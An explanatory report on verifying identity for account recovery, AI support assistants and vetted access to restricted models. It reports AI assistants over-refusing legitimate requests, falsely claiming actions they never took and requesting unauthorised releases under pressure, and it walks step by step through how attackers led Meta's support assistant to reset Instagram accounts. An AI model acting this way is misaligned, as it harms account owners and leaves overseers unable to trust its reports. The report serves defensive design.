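Help-desk workers, especially those at an outside contractor, have often never heard the employee speak, so an impostor may not need to imitate the employee's voice. Voice cloning matters more when the listener knows the employee, as a manager does. Experiments suggest that neither help-desk workers nor managers should rely on a caller's voice to confirm identity.

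Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service, using two short recordings of each. One group of 304 listeners judged whether pairs of clips had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they judged the speaker to be the same about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so the clones must have captured much of what makes a voice recognisable. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones.

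British listeners did worse with clones made from about four minutes of recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that 50 listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human. In a repeat with another 50 listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the clips, which may have made real speech harder to recognise as human.

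*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game. They identified 71.2% of fake clips, but only 61.3% of those made with commercial services. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed since a similar study in 2021, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, so people had become more likely to call a genuine voice fake. Practice with instant feedback raised overall accuracy from 67% to 71%, but the improvement stopped after about 20 clips.

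Only one of these experiments used scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played short fraud scripts to 22 people, who classified 37.5% of the clips correctly, often with moderate or high confidence. The sample is too small to show that people do worse than chance, and the voices were generic, not cloned. None of the four studies tested a live conversation, in which a worker could ask questions but would also be under pressure to help.

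Even the better results would be of little use to a help desk, because almost all its callers are honest. Suppose 10 of the example company's 2,600 yearly requests are fraudulent and all 10 callers use cloned voices. Staff with Müller and Choong's accuracy rates would catch about seven. They would also suspect 36% of the 2,590 honest callers, about 930, so less than 1% of their suspicions would be correct.

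In the same study, software was 94.5% accurate, much better than people. If its error rate were the same for fakes and honest callers, it would miss about one fake every two years, out of 10 a year, and wrongly flag about 140 honest callers a year.

But Müller and Choong warn that such detectors often fail on voice systems they were not trained on, and no detector catches an impostor who speaks in their own voice. A help desk should therefore give no weight to a familiar or natural-sounding voice when checking identity.

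### A recovery procedure

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current edition of SP 800-63-4, list four ways to recover an account:

- a code that the owner saved in advance
- a code sent to an address on file
- a code sent to a trusted contact
- a repeat of the original identity check

Under NIST's rules for US government services, an organisation may let a support agent handle account recovery in some other way, but only after a documented risk analysis. Private companies can adopt these rules voluntarily.

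The guidelines grade logins by strength. To recover an account with ordinary multi-factor login (level 2), the owner must present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, present one code plus an authenticator they still have, or repeat the identity check. Level 3 requires a hardware-protected key that nobody can copy, but its recovery rules are the same as level 2's unless the owner originally proved their identity in person and gave a biometric sample. Someone could therefore use a printed code and an emailed one to recover an administrator's account without the hardware key. The procedure below sets stricter rules for administrators.

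1. Classify the account. The worker checks what the account can do and what the caller still has. Someone who has forgotten a password but can still log in another way should use that route, which NIST does not count as recovery. A single procedure for everyone would be easier to teach, but it would either burden ordinary staff or protect administrators too little. Classification fails if the list of privileges is out of date. Ordinary accounts need real checks too, since the Clorox intruder started with one and used it to choose a better target.

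2. Refuse privileged resets by phone. The login system should enforce this, so that a worker who believes the caller still cannot help. Diallo recommends that front-line staff have no power to reset passwords or second factors. After checking a caller's identity they can issue a temporary code, which expires and which the system can refuse to issue for administrators. The same limit should apply to an AI support assistant. A locked-out administrator can show identity documents in person or, if they work remotely, repeat the original identity check. Comparing them with a biometric sample taken in person is stronger, but the company then has to store sensitive data. All these options take time, so a second administrator should be ready to do urgent work in the meantime.

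3. Make an out-of-band check. The worker ends the call before contacting the employee, and ignores any contact details that changed recently. A saved code is a cheap alternative, but people lose them. NIST lets a code sent by text or voice last 10 minutes, one sent by email 24 hours and one sent by post within the contiguous United States 21 days. A text is quick, but criminals can take over a phone number by getting the network to move it to another SIM card. NIST treats the phone network as a "restricted" way to authenticate, which organisations may use only if they accept the risk and offer an alternative. Email is no help if the employee needs the lost login to read it.

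4. Get a manager's confirmation. The help desk finds the manager in the staff directory, and the manager contacts the employee in person or on a known number before approving the request in the ticket system. Asking the caller to name the manager, as Clorox's fallback did, is much weaker. The manager should place the call, because a cloned voice could fool someone who merely answers one. NIST's nearest equivalent is the trusted contact, whom the owner chooses in advance and who passes on a recovery code. Either way, the company needs deputies for people on leave, and a busy manager may approve without calling.

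5. Impose a delay. NIST accepts that recovery may involve a long wait but sets no standard length. One reasonable choice is 24 hours for administrators and none for ordinary accounts that have passed the other checks. The wait gives the real owner a chance to object, so the first notice has to go out when it begins. The cost is lost work and constant pressure to make exceptions for senior people. A fixed delay also works badly over holidays. The M&S intruders got in on the Thursday before Easter, when an employee might not have read a warning for days.

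6. Notify the owner. NIST requires a notice after every recovery, sent to all the owner's electronic addresses on file, with instructions for anyone who did not make the request. It also requires services to support at least two addresses, which helps when an impostor controls one mailbox. For level 3 accounts, a letter must go out as well. Notices cost almost nothing if the system sends them automatically, although people learn to ignore frequent ones. An employee who reports a false request should be able to freeze the account with less proof than it takes to reopen it. NIST reasons that leaving a compromised authenticator active usually does more harm than disabling a sound one by mistake.

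7. Limit the restored session. For the first day, the account might open email and ordinary documents but not change prompts, issue keys, export data or enrol another device. Unit 42 handled a case in which an impostor persuaded IT support to reset an executive's second factor. The intruder had begun to list permissions and files when an automatic rule flagged the unfamiliar device and location and blocked further progress. Diallo also recommends tying administrators' sessions to one network address and demanding a fresh login before sensitive actions. An honest employee with a replacement laptop will trigger the same rules, so the company should register the new laptop before handing it over.

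### What the checks cost the example company

The rates below are assumptions, which the company should replace with results from its own test calls. Of the 2,600 requests a year, 10 are fraudulent. The company compares two methods of checking identity. The first is asking personal questions, and the second is an out-of-band check followed by a manager's confirmation.

| | Personal questions | Out-of-band check and manager's confirmation |
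|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent requests let through | 30% | 2% |
| Expected takeovers a year | 3 | 0.2, or one every five years |
| Chance of at least one takeover in a year | 97% | 18% |
| Honest requests delayed | None | 5%, about 130 a year |

The stronger checks prevent 2.8 takeovers a year. If each delay costs four hours of work at $100 an hour, the 130 delays cost $52,000. Ten minutes of staff time on each of the 2,600 requests adds about $43,000. The company pays about $95,000 a year, or $34,000 for each takeover it prevents. If only one request a year were fraudulent, the cost would rise to about $340,000 for each takeover prevented. Many takeovers would cost the company less than $340,000, especially if it noticed them quickly, but Clorox attributes losses of $380 million to resets on two employees' accounts.

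Suppose an out-of-band check lets through 10% of impostors and a manager's approval lets through 20%. If the two checks fail independently, together they let through 2%. But if both run through the same company chat system and an impostor controls the employee's chat account, the manager's approval may add nothing. The combined rate would then be 10%, or one takeover a year at ten attempts a year. The two checks should therefore use different channels.

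The average also doesn't show which accounts impostors target. If two-thirds of them go after privileged accounts, as in Unit 42's cases, then two of the three takeovers expected each year when the help desk relies on personal questions would be of privileged accounts, even though administrators make only about 130 of the 2,600 requests. NIST advises services to encourage users to set up a second authenticator so that fewer of them need account recovery. If a spare hardware key let administrators restore their own access nine times in ten, 13 requests a year would remain, few enough for the company to check each person's identity face to face.

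## Letting an AI assistant act on account and access requests

An AI assistant could answer most of the example company's 2,600 yearly reset requests, at any hour and by the same procedure each time. If the procedure has a flaw, the assistant will also give strangers access to other people's accounts at any hour. This happened at Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, in the spring of 2026.

### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

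Meta introduced its support assistant in December 2025, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts*. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Meta announced in March that the assistant would serve every Facebook and Instagram account and could reset passwords. Meta had long offered little human help to people who lost access to their accounts.

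Krebs on Security (2026) describes the attack from a video that hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram:

1. The attacker made their connection appear to come from near the owner's home town and asked for a password reset.
2. The attacker opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to attach a new email address to the account.
3. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address.
4. The attacker used the code to set a new password.

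The first step probably helped because Meta's systems treated a familiar location as evidence that the user was the account's real owner. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* quotes a Meta blog post that advertised this kind of recognition. Anyone can fake a location with a cheap commercial service.

Meta described the incident in letters to state attorneys general. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska on 5 June, states that the system emailed a reset link to an address "not previously associated with the account" when it should have rejected the request. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links the same day. It then required the owners of affected accounts to pass a security check before logging in.

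Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to 17 April. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that about 34,000 accounts were affected, and that attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The official number may be slightly too high, since Meta told Nebraska that account owners could have made some of the resets it counted there.

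Reports conflict on whether multi-factor authentication stopped the attack. Meta says the attackers could log in only to accounts without it, and the hackers themselves said the method failed on protected accounts. But the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong said she lost a secondary account that had it enabled, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, and MacRumors also reports apparent bypasses. Meta's count in the Nebraska letter doesn't show whether any protected accounts were breached, because Meta counted only accounts without multi-factor authentication. Since Meta and the hackers agree, multi-factor authentication probably blocked most attempts, though perhaps not all.

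The date of the fix is also in dispute. A Meta spokesman said on Monday 1 June that the company had already fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that on Tuesday more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some hackers said Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the function behind it running, but nobody has confirmed this. Some of Tuesday's victims may have just noticed an earlier theft. A defender can avoid this uncertainty by testing a fix by calling the function directly on the server, as well as through the app.

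### The check that was missing

Security experts mostly blamed the decision to give a chatbot such powers. "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls," Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift said in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*. Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended and that a separate piece of code, because of a bug, failed to compare the new address with the one on file.

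Either way, the assistant could change an account, and in practice nothing else checked whether the request met the conditions for doing so. If Meta's explanation is correct, its engineers had meant the surrounding software to make the comparison and didn't notice that it failed to. A routine test that requested a reset to an address not on file, and checked whether the system refused, would have exposed the bug.

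The code in step 3 gave no protection because it went to an email address the attacker had chosen, so it proved only that the attacker could read email sent there.

Computer scientists call this kind of error a confused deputy. A stranger who has no right to change an account gets the assistant, which has the right to change any account, to do it for them. The fix is to allow the change only if the requester has proved their right to make it, whatever the assistant concludes from the conversation. Ordinary code has to make this check, because its result does not depend on the requester's tone or story.

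Before the repair, the flow was:

1. The requester names an account and supplies an email address.
2. The assistant accepts the claim of ownership and calls the reset tool.
3. The tool sends proof of ownership to the supplied address.
4. The requester sets a new password.

A safer flow would be:

1. The requester names an account. The assistant can pass the account's name to the reset tool, but the tool has no field for an email address.
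2. The tool looks up the address on file, ignores any address that changed recently, and sends a code there.
3. The requester types the code into a separate form, which the assistant cannot fill in or skip.
4. The tool checks the code and issues a permission that covers one password change on one account and expires within minutes.
5. The requester sets a new password, and the system notifies the owner at every address on file.

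Meta promised to compare addresses before any reset, which is the central part of this procedure, as a condition of relaunching the tool. The other steps go further. Because of the field left out of step 1, even an attacker who completely controls the assistant can only make it send the real owner an unwanted email. Changing the address on file is a separate action that only someone already logged in can take.

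The flow still fails if the attacker controls the owner's mailbox or tricks the owner into reading out the code. Owners who have also lost access to their mailbox can't use this flow and need the human recovery checks described earlier.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, doubts that fixing the assistant itself can work. He argues that Meta can block one trick, but nobody can block the many others as a class, so chatbots are not trustworthy enough to act on account requests. He is right about any design where persuading the assistant is enough to change an account. The objection is much weaker when persuading the assistant achieves nothing, since the company then mainly has to worry about bugs in a small piece of code that it can test exhaustively.

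### Why a claim of authority proves nothing

A language model receives messages as text, so if an administrator and an impostor type the same sentence, the model gets the same input, however capable it is. The model may notice an implausible detail or unusual pressure, but an impostor who has studied the company can avoid both. Only the software around the model can supply better evidence, for example by attaching the sender's logged-in identity where the sender's text cannot alter it.

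A person who has proved their identity may still lack permission for what they request. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions that a single confident message tends to confuse: who is speaking, whether evidence supports their claims, and whether they have permission for the action. For example, a real administrator may have no right to read a particular customer's conversations.

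The developers' published guidance is similar. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message contains text that is supposedly from the operator, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user, although it can be less wary when the text only asks for more caution. When another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat this only as a report that someone approved. OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority by default to outside text such as a bug report.

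A business can undo this guidance by accident. If it instructs the assistant in the system prompt to reset passwords for staff, but the software doesn't identify which users are staff, the assistant can rely only on the requester's claim.

### How often agents give in

Two experiments from late 2026 measured how models respond to deceptive requests to act. Both gave the model tools and a reason to be helpful, though neither simulated a help desk.

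*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as personal assistants with access to simulated payment, work and password-storage apps. Another model played the attacker, posing as a relative, colleague or other trusted contact, and could reach the assistant only by message. The researchers wrote the 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant made an unauthorised payment or gave away sensitive information such as a password.

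In Chinese, attacks succeeded in 16.9% of tasks against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and in 84.3% against the small open model Qwen3-8B. In English, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%, but the researchers did not test GPT-6. Workplace scenarios, the closest to an impersonated colleague at a help desk, had the lowest success rate in Chinese, at 31.7%, but the rate in English was 65.0%. The attackers were persistent and well informed, so these results don't predict how often ordinary fraud attempts would succeed.

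The assistants could have checked many of the attackers' claims, for instance by calling the relative in question. On average they checked about 14.5% of these claims in the Chinese tasks, and every model checked less than a third. Attacks succeeded far more often once the researchers removed these ways of checking. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the assistant's call and confirmed the story, after which some assistants went ahead more confidently than before.

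A safety prompt cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%. When attackers added prompt injection, meaning text written to override a model's instructions, the rate rose to 45.0%. GPT-5.4 also refused 55% of legitimate requests with the safety prompt and 45% without it, and both rates are too high for a working help desk.

With a different model, GLM-5, the safety prompt lowered the success rate from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the model more often claimed to have done things it hadn't. He and colleagues counted 221 such claims, up from 187. One assistant said it had called the police when it had not used any tool. An assistant's statement in a chat transcript that it verified someone's identity is therefore poor evidence that it did, and an auditor needs the identity-checking tool's own records.

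Boots ran 1,260 simulated episodes with one small model, Qwen3-4B. In a typical attack, the model was working on a briefing that it had agreed to help prepare and check. Another agent pressed for publication, which the user had not approved. In 60 matched pairs, reminding the model of its agreement raised the share of episodes with an unauthorised release request from 43.3% to 96.7%.

Claiming an official role made no difference in the same experiment because the model asked for the unauthorised release in all 60 cases even without the claim, so the result doesn't show that models resist invented authority. Boots also cites work by Meincke and colleagues in which appeals to authority could make models more compliant with objectionable requests.

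Telling the model more about where a report came from raised violations from 47.5% to 76.25%. Giving it trusted results about the evidence, along with instructions to check what the user had permitted, reduced violations to 15%. The test used one small model and two invented tasks, so it can't establish how large these effects would be in a commercial assistant. A 15% violation rate would still be far too high if every request took effect. In Boots's set-up, however, a gateway outside the model enforced the user's actual permissions in every condition, so a company with the same arrangement could treat the remaining violations as alerts to investigate.

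### Consistency against repetition

The Next Web contrasts Meta's assistant with a human agent, who "would have verified the caller's identity". The Clorox calls give reason to doubt that. Code that works correctly checks identity on every request and records each check. Automation can also help honest users. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated agents had increased by 30% the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in 2025. That figure does not measure how many strangers gained access to accounts.

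The main argument against automation is that attackers can exploit one flaw thousands of times before anybody notices, as Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out. Meta's flaw went undiscovered for 44 days. The 20,225 affected accounts average about 460 a day, although many of the thefts probably came at the end, when instructions were circulating publicly. Some victims then found that the assistant could not restore their accounts and that they had no human to ask.

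Invented figures for the example company show why it matters to limit how often an attack can be repeated. With the stronger human checks, its help desk lets through 0.2 impostors a year. Suppose an assistant backed by code lets through none while the code works, but each year there is a 5% chance of a flaw that lets everyone through. If attackers use that flaw to take over all 400 employees' accounts, the expected number of takeovers is 0.05 × 400, or 20 a year, which is a hundred times the help desk's figure.

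The company could set the reset tool to stop after 20 resets in a day until a person has investigated. It normally handles about ten each working day, so if requests arrive independently, legitimate requests would trigger the stop less than once a year. An attacker could take over at most 20 accounts before someone investigated, and if that person found the flaw, the expected number of accounts lost would fall to one a year. That is still five times the human figure, and a patient attacker could stay below the limit. The company therefore also needs the notices to owners, and it should keep administrators' accounts out of the automatic route.

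### Which requests to hand over

The company can sort requests by what its code can confirm without relying on the requester's story, and by how much damage a mistake would do.

| The assistant may | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the request | Code outside the model confirms the requester and their right to the action, and a mistake would affect only one ordinary account | Sending a reset code to the address on file; cancelling the requester's own API key |
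| Prepare it for a person | Code confirms the requester, but someone has to judge whether they need what they ask for | A wider role on a project; a new key with a higher spending limit |
| Only pass it on | Code cannot confirm the requester, or the action affects an administrator, releases other people's data or changes a safeguard | A lost phone and mailbox; an administrator's reset; a police request; a change to the system prompt |

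As at a human help desk, freezing an account should take less proof than reopening it. The daily limit should cover freezes as well, or an attacker could lock out the whole company.

A less obvious weakness of the middle row is that a well-written ticket can make an impostor's claim look like an established fact. In one of Boots's control conditions, the model marked unsupported claims as verified in 38 of 60 episodes. The ticket should therefore separate what the requester said from what the company's systems confirmed, and the approver should get the confirmations directly from those systems. For requests involving prompts and safeguards, the assistant's role ends when it passes on the request, which then goes to two-person approval.

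An urgent tone or a senior person's name should never move a request up the table, because if the assistant can make exceptions, impostors will ask for them.

### The assistant as an insider

Some researchers want insider-risk programmes to cover AI assistants with standing access to accounts, because such assistants closely resemble employees. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes this for models in high-stakes US government work. It notes that most existing rules define an insider as a person. It recommends adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and controls that hold even if the model evades both.

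They are concerned about a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they acknowledge that such behaviour in controlled tests may not carry over to real use. But the official definitions they rely on also cover unwitting harm, and so fit a deceived assistant well. At the example company, the programme would give the assistant a named owner, review its tools whenever its job changes, and ensure that someone on duty can suspend its credential without the assistant's cooperation.

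## Deciding outside applications for restricted models, relaxed safeguards and user data

A help desk can check an employee against contact details it already holds. Someone applying for a restricted model, or a police officer asking for a user's conversations, may never have dealt with the company before, so the company has to find out who they are, whether they represent the institution they name, and whether they should get what they ask for. Refusing everyone would keep impostors out but also turn away researchers who find flaws and police trying to save a life.

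### Vetted access for security work

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills needed to find and fix a flaw also help people exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of looser safeguards for vetted applicants. The conditions below come from the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

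| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work | Also proof of the team's record, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report | Also authority to test such systems, and the tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
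| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

In a test reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under Defense Access, and 34 succeeded under Red Team Access. An impostor approved for Red Team Access therefore gains far more than one approved for Defense Access, which justifies the slower review for Red Team Access.

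Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a certification body's directory, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It relies more on applicants' word about their own security, requiring Red Team applicants to attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. Anthropic's console can enforce some other conditions, for example by keeping a workspace inactive until its administrator turns off API keys.

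Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Approval covers work on the member's own systems, and serving customers requires a separate application.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI accepts individuals and organisations for Daybreak Blue but only organisations for Daybreak Red, which loosens safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models and gives access to specialised ones. Organisations need further approval to use the most advanced of these, GPT-6 Cyber, and its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Approval takes effect only when an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects, which limits the damage if OpenAI approves an organisation whose other accounts are poorly protected.

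OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to add the required hardware key, a month later than Biometric Update had reported. A member who removes the key can lose access and must then repeat the identity check. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect vetting to stop all misuse. An approved person can still lend their login to someone else.

### Why a genuine affiliation is not enough in biology

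OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's mission. Under the terms, the organisation must declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and tell OpenAI if anything in its application changes.

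OpenAI has separate access rules for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes opening such tools to vetted partners. OpenAI limited its life-sciences models at their April launch to selected enterprise customers with strong security and a legitimate research purpose, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic also has a verification programme for the life sciences, and it offered possible exemptions from its biology filters to rare-disease projects that it funds.

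*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes cases that checking the institution would not have settled. In May 2026 a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Anthropic blocked the researchers involved but did not name them, partly because exposure could harm legitimate work. It also conceded that vaccine research often uses the same methods as weapons research. A reviewer therefore has to judge the project as well as the person, and someone has to monitor what happens after approval.

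A developer can also reduce the number of people who need an exemption. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. When the ordinary filter lets more harmless requests through, reviewers have fewer to decide, but looser filters also help anyone who would have failed the vetting.

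### RUSI's map of access and risk

Researchers who test a model's safety often need more than relaxed refusals. They may ask to retrain the model or look inside it. Developers mostly negotiate such requests case by case. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, propose a common way to describe them. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts. Google supported the project. The framework covers outside evaluators of closed models, but not regulators, police or openly published models.

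The framework has three levels of access. At AL1, or black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers. AL2, or grey-box access, adds partial views of the model's workings and may allow fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). AL3, or white-box access, gives access to the weights, the training data and the internal documentation.

Hurel and colleagues then rate each type of access against eight risks. A high rating (H) means the access is a main route to the harm, and the harm would be much harder to cause without it. Medium (M) means the access helps substantially, and low (L) means it contributes little or indirectly. A dash marks a combination they did not rate.

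| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Model internals, read only | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Model internals, with changes | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration, including system prompts | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
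| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

Permission to change the model has more high risk ratings than any other type of access. Even plain prompting carries a medium risk of model theft, because someone can train an imitation on the model's answers. Stolen credentials and lingering access appear in most rows of the table, so expiry dates matter for nearly every grant of access.

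The ratings are expert judgements, and a dash does not always mean there is no risk. The row for connected tools has a dash for stolen credentials, but another table in the same paper lists them as a risk of that access, which can include login tokens. The matrix also does not consider who the applicant is, so a reviewer can use it to decide which safeguards a grant needs but still has to establish whether the applicant is genuine.

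### One application, from arrival to decision

Suppose five researchers at a small university write to the example company. They want to know whether the safeguards on its unreleased model survive fine-tuning. They ask for six months of access to prompt the model with reduced refusals, permission to fine-tune it, the company's own test results and a copy of the weights.

1. Verify the institution. The reviewer finds the university in a national register and takes the phone number from there, ignoring the links and numbers in the application. This exposes an invented institution or a lookalike website. A newly registered company needs more checking, since anyone can register one.

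2. Verify the person's role. The switchboard connects the reviewer to the lead researcher, who confirms that she applied. The research office confirms that she may sign for the university and that the other four belong to her team. Emailing her would prove less, because a thief with control of her mailbox could reply.

3. Grant the narrowest access that answers the research question. The reviewer takes each item separately:

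| Request | Main risks in the matrix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with reduced refusals | Bypassing safeguards (high), theft (medium) | Yes, for five named accounts, with logging and a cap on volume |
| Fine-tuning | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use and lingering access (all high) | Yes, on a separate copy inside the company's systems, which staff later delete |
| Internal test results | Accidental exposure (high) | Not until the researchers finish, since the results list known weaknesses and could steer an independent test |
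| Copy of the weights | Theft and accidental exposure (both high) | No, since the team can fine-tune without holding them |

4. Set an expiry date. The team expects eight weeks of work, so its access ends automatically after ten. An extension requires a new request, which is a small nuisance for the researchers but stops the company from forgetting the accounts.

5. Log the reason. The record names the reviewer, the evidence, the source of each phone number and the grounds for each refusal. Without it, the next reviewer could not tell a considered exception from a mistake.

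6. Recheck when circumstances change. In week five, one researcher leaves for a rival AI company. The university has promised to report such changes, and the company closes that account the same day. Promises get forgotten, so the reviewer also calls the research office halfway through.

Meta's experience supports the refusal in the last row of the table. In February 2023 the company gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of accidental exposure.

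Narrow access can also weaken the research. Casper and others, whom Hurel and colleagues cite, argue that an evaluator who sees only prompts and answers may misjudge why a model behaves as it does. If the university team finds that a safeguard fails and needs to know why, the company could let the team inspect the relevant internal signals on the company's machines. The published results should state what access the team had, so that readers don't mistake a limited test for a full one.

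### Emergency requests from stolen police accounts

Police normally need a court order or other legal process to obtain a user's data. In an emergency, US law allows a provider to release data voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury and that the danger leaves no time to wait. No judge reviews the request first, so the provider's check is often the only one.

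Criminals exploit this by sending emergency requests from police email accounts they have stolen or bought. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police in 2021. In November 2024, the FBI warned companies that criminals were selling access to government email accounts and offering to guide buyers through the requests.

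A federal case in Brooklyn shows that an impostor may need little more than access to an official's email account. Prosecutors said that in 2022 Nicholas Ceraolo used a Bangladeshi police officer's account to contact a social media company. He accused one of its users of child extortion and of threatening officials, and the company gave him the user's address, phone number and email address. He also tried to use the account to buy a licence from a facial recognition company that does not sell to the public. He and a co-defendant pleaded guilty in 2024. Because the same stolen identity could be used to request user data and to apply for a restricted product, the teams handling these requests should share their warnings.

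None of these accounts involves an AI developer, but a developer could make the same mistake and might release more sensitive material, since people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work. OpenAI's emergency policy follows much the same terms as US law. OpenAI reported about one emergency request a week in the first half of 2026, few enough for it to telephone every police force that sends one. The count can't show how many requests were forged, because a company that believes a forgery will count it as genuine.

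The six steps used for the university apply here too, but within minutes:

- Staff begin by preserving the data and preparing it for release. Neither action reveals anything, and both save time if the request proves genuine.
- They find the police force's number in an official directory and ask the duty desk whether the officer works there and sent the request. An official email domain is no substitute, because a thief using a real account passes that test. If a foreign force doesn't answer, many countries have a cybercrime contact point that works around the clock.
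- They check that the account of the danger explains why this user's data would help. The FBI also advised companies to look for doctored logos and signatures, and for legal references that don't fit the country the request comes from.
- They release only what the emergency requires. Finding a suicidal user may take a phone number and a recent IP address, but not a year of conversations.
- They log the call and the reason, treat the approval as covering one disclosure, and require a new request or a court order for anything more.

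If staff cannot confirm that the officer is genuine but the danger looks real, they can call the police where the user appears to be, using a number they found themselves. Help may then reach the user without the company giving any data to the person who asked. This works less well when the company doesn't know where the user is, and in some countries contacting local police could put the user at risk.

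### Wrong refusals and appeals

An over-cautious reviewer can cause serious harm, especially in an emergency. Suppose the example company receives 50 emergency requests a year, of which two are forged. If staff refuse anything that looks irregular, they might stop both forgeries but also turn away 10% of the 48 genuine requests, or about five a year. Suppose calling back also stops both forgeries but leaves only one genuine request unconfirmed. The company then makes four fewer wrong refusals, but delays every genuine request by the length of a phone call. These rates are invented, but a company can estimate its own by reviewing old requests. A senior lawyer should be on call to reconsider any refusal at once, but should not be able to skip the call-back, because an impostor would appeal too.

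For researchers, a wrong refusal more often means lost work. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that Anthropic approved the poster immediately but OpenAI refused them even though they had passed its identity check. Support staff reportedly had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, but it matches OpenAI's published rule that support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. The rule protects staff from persuasive impostors, but it gives no remedy when the system is wrong. OpenAI has already had to remove some members' access because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

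Genuine small institutions may also lack the expected paperwork. A five-person laboratory, for example, is unlikely to have a named lead for insider threats. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another forum user complains that ordinary academics outside the major research centres, including in Brazil, get blanket refusals. OpenAI admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but the program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

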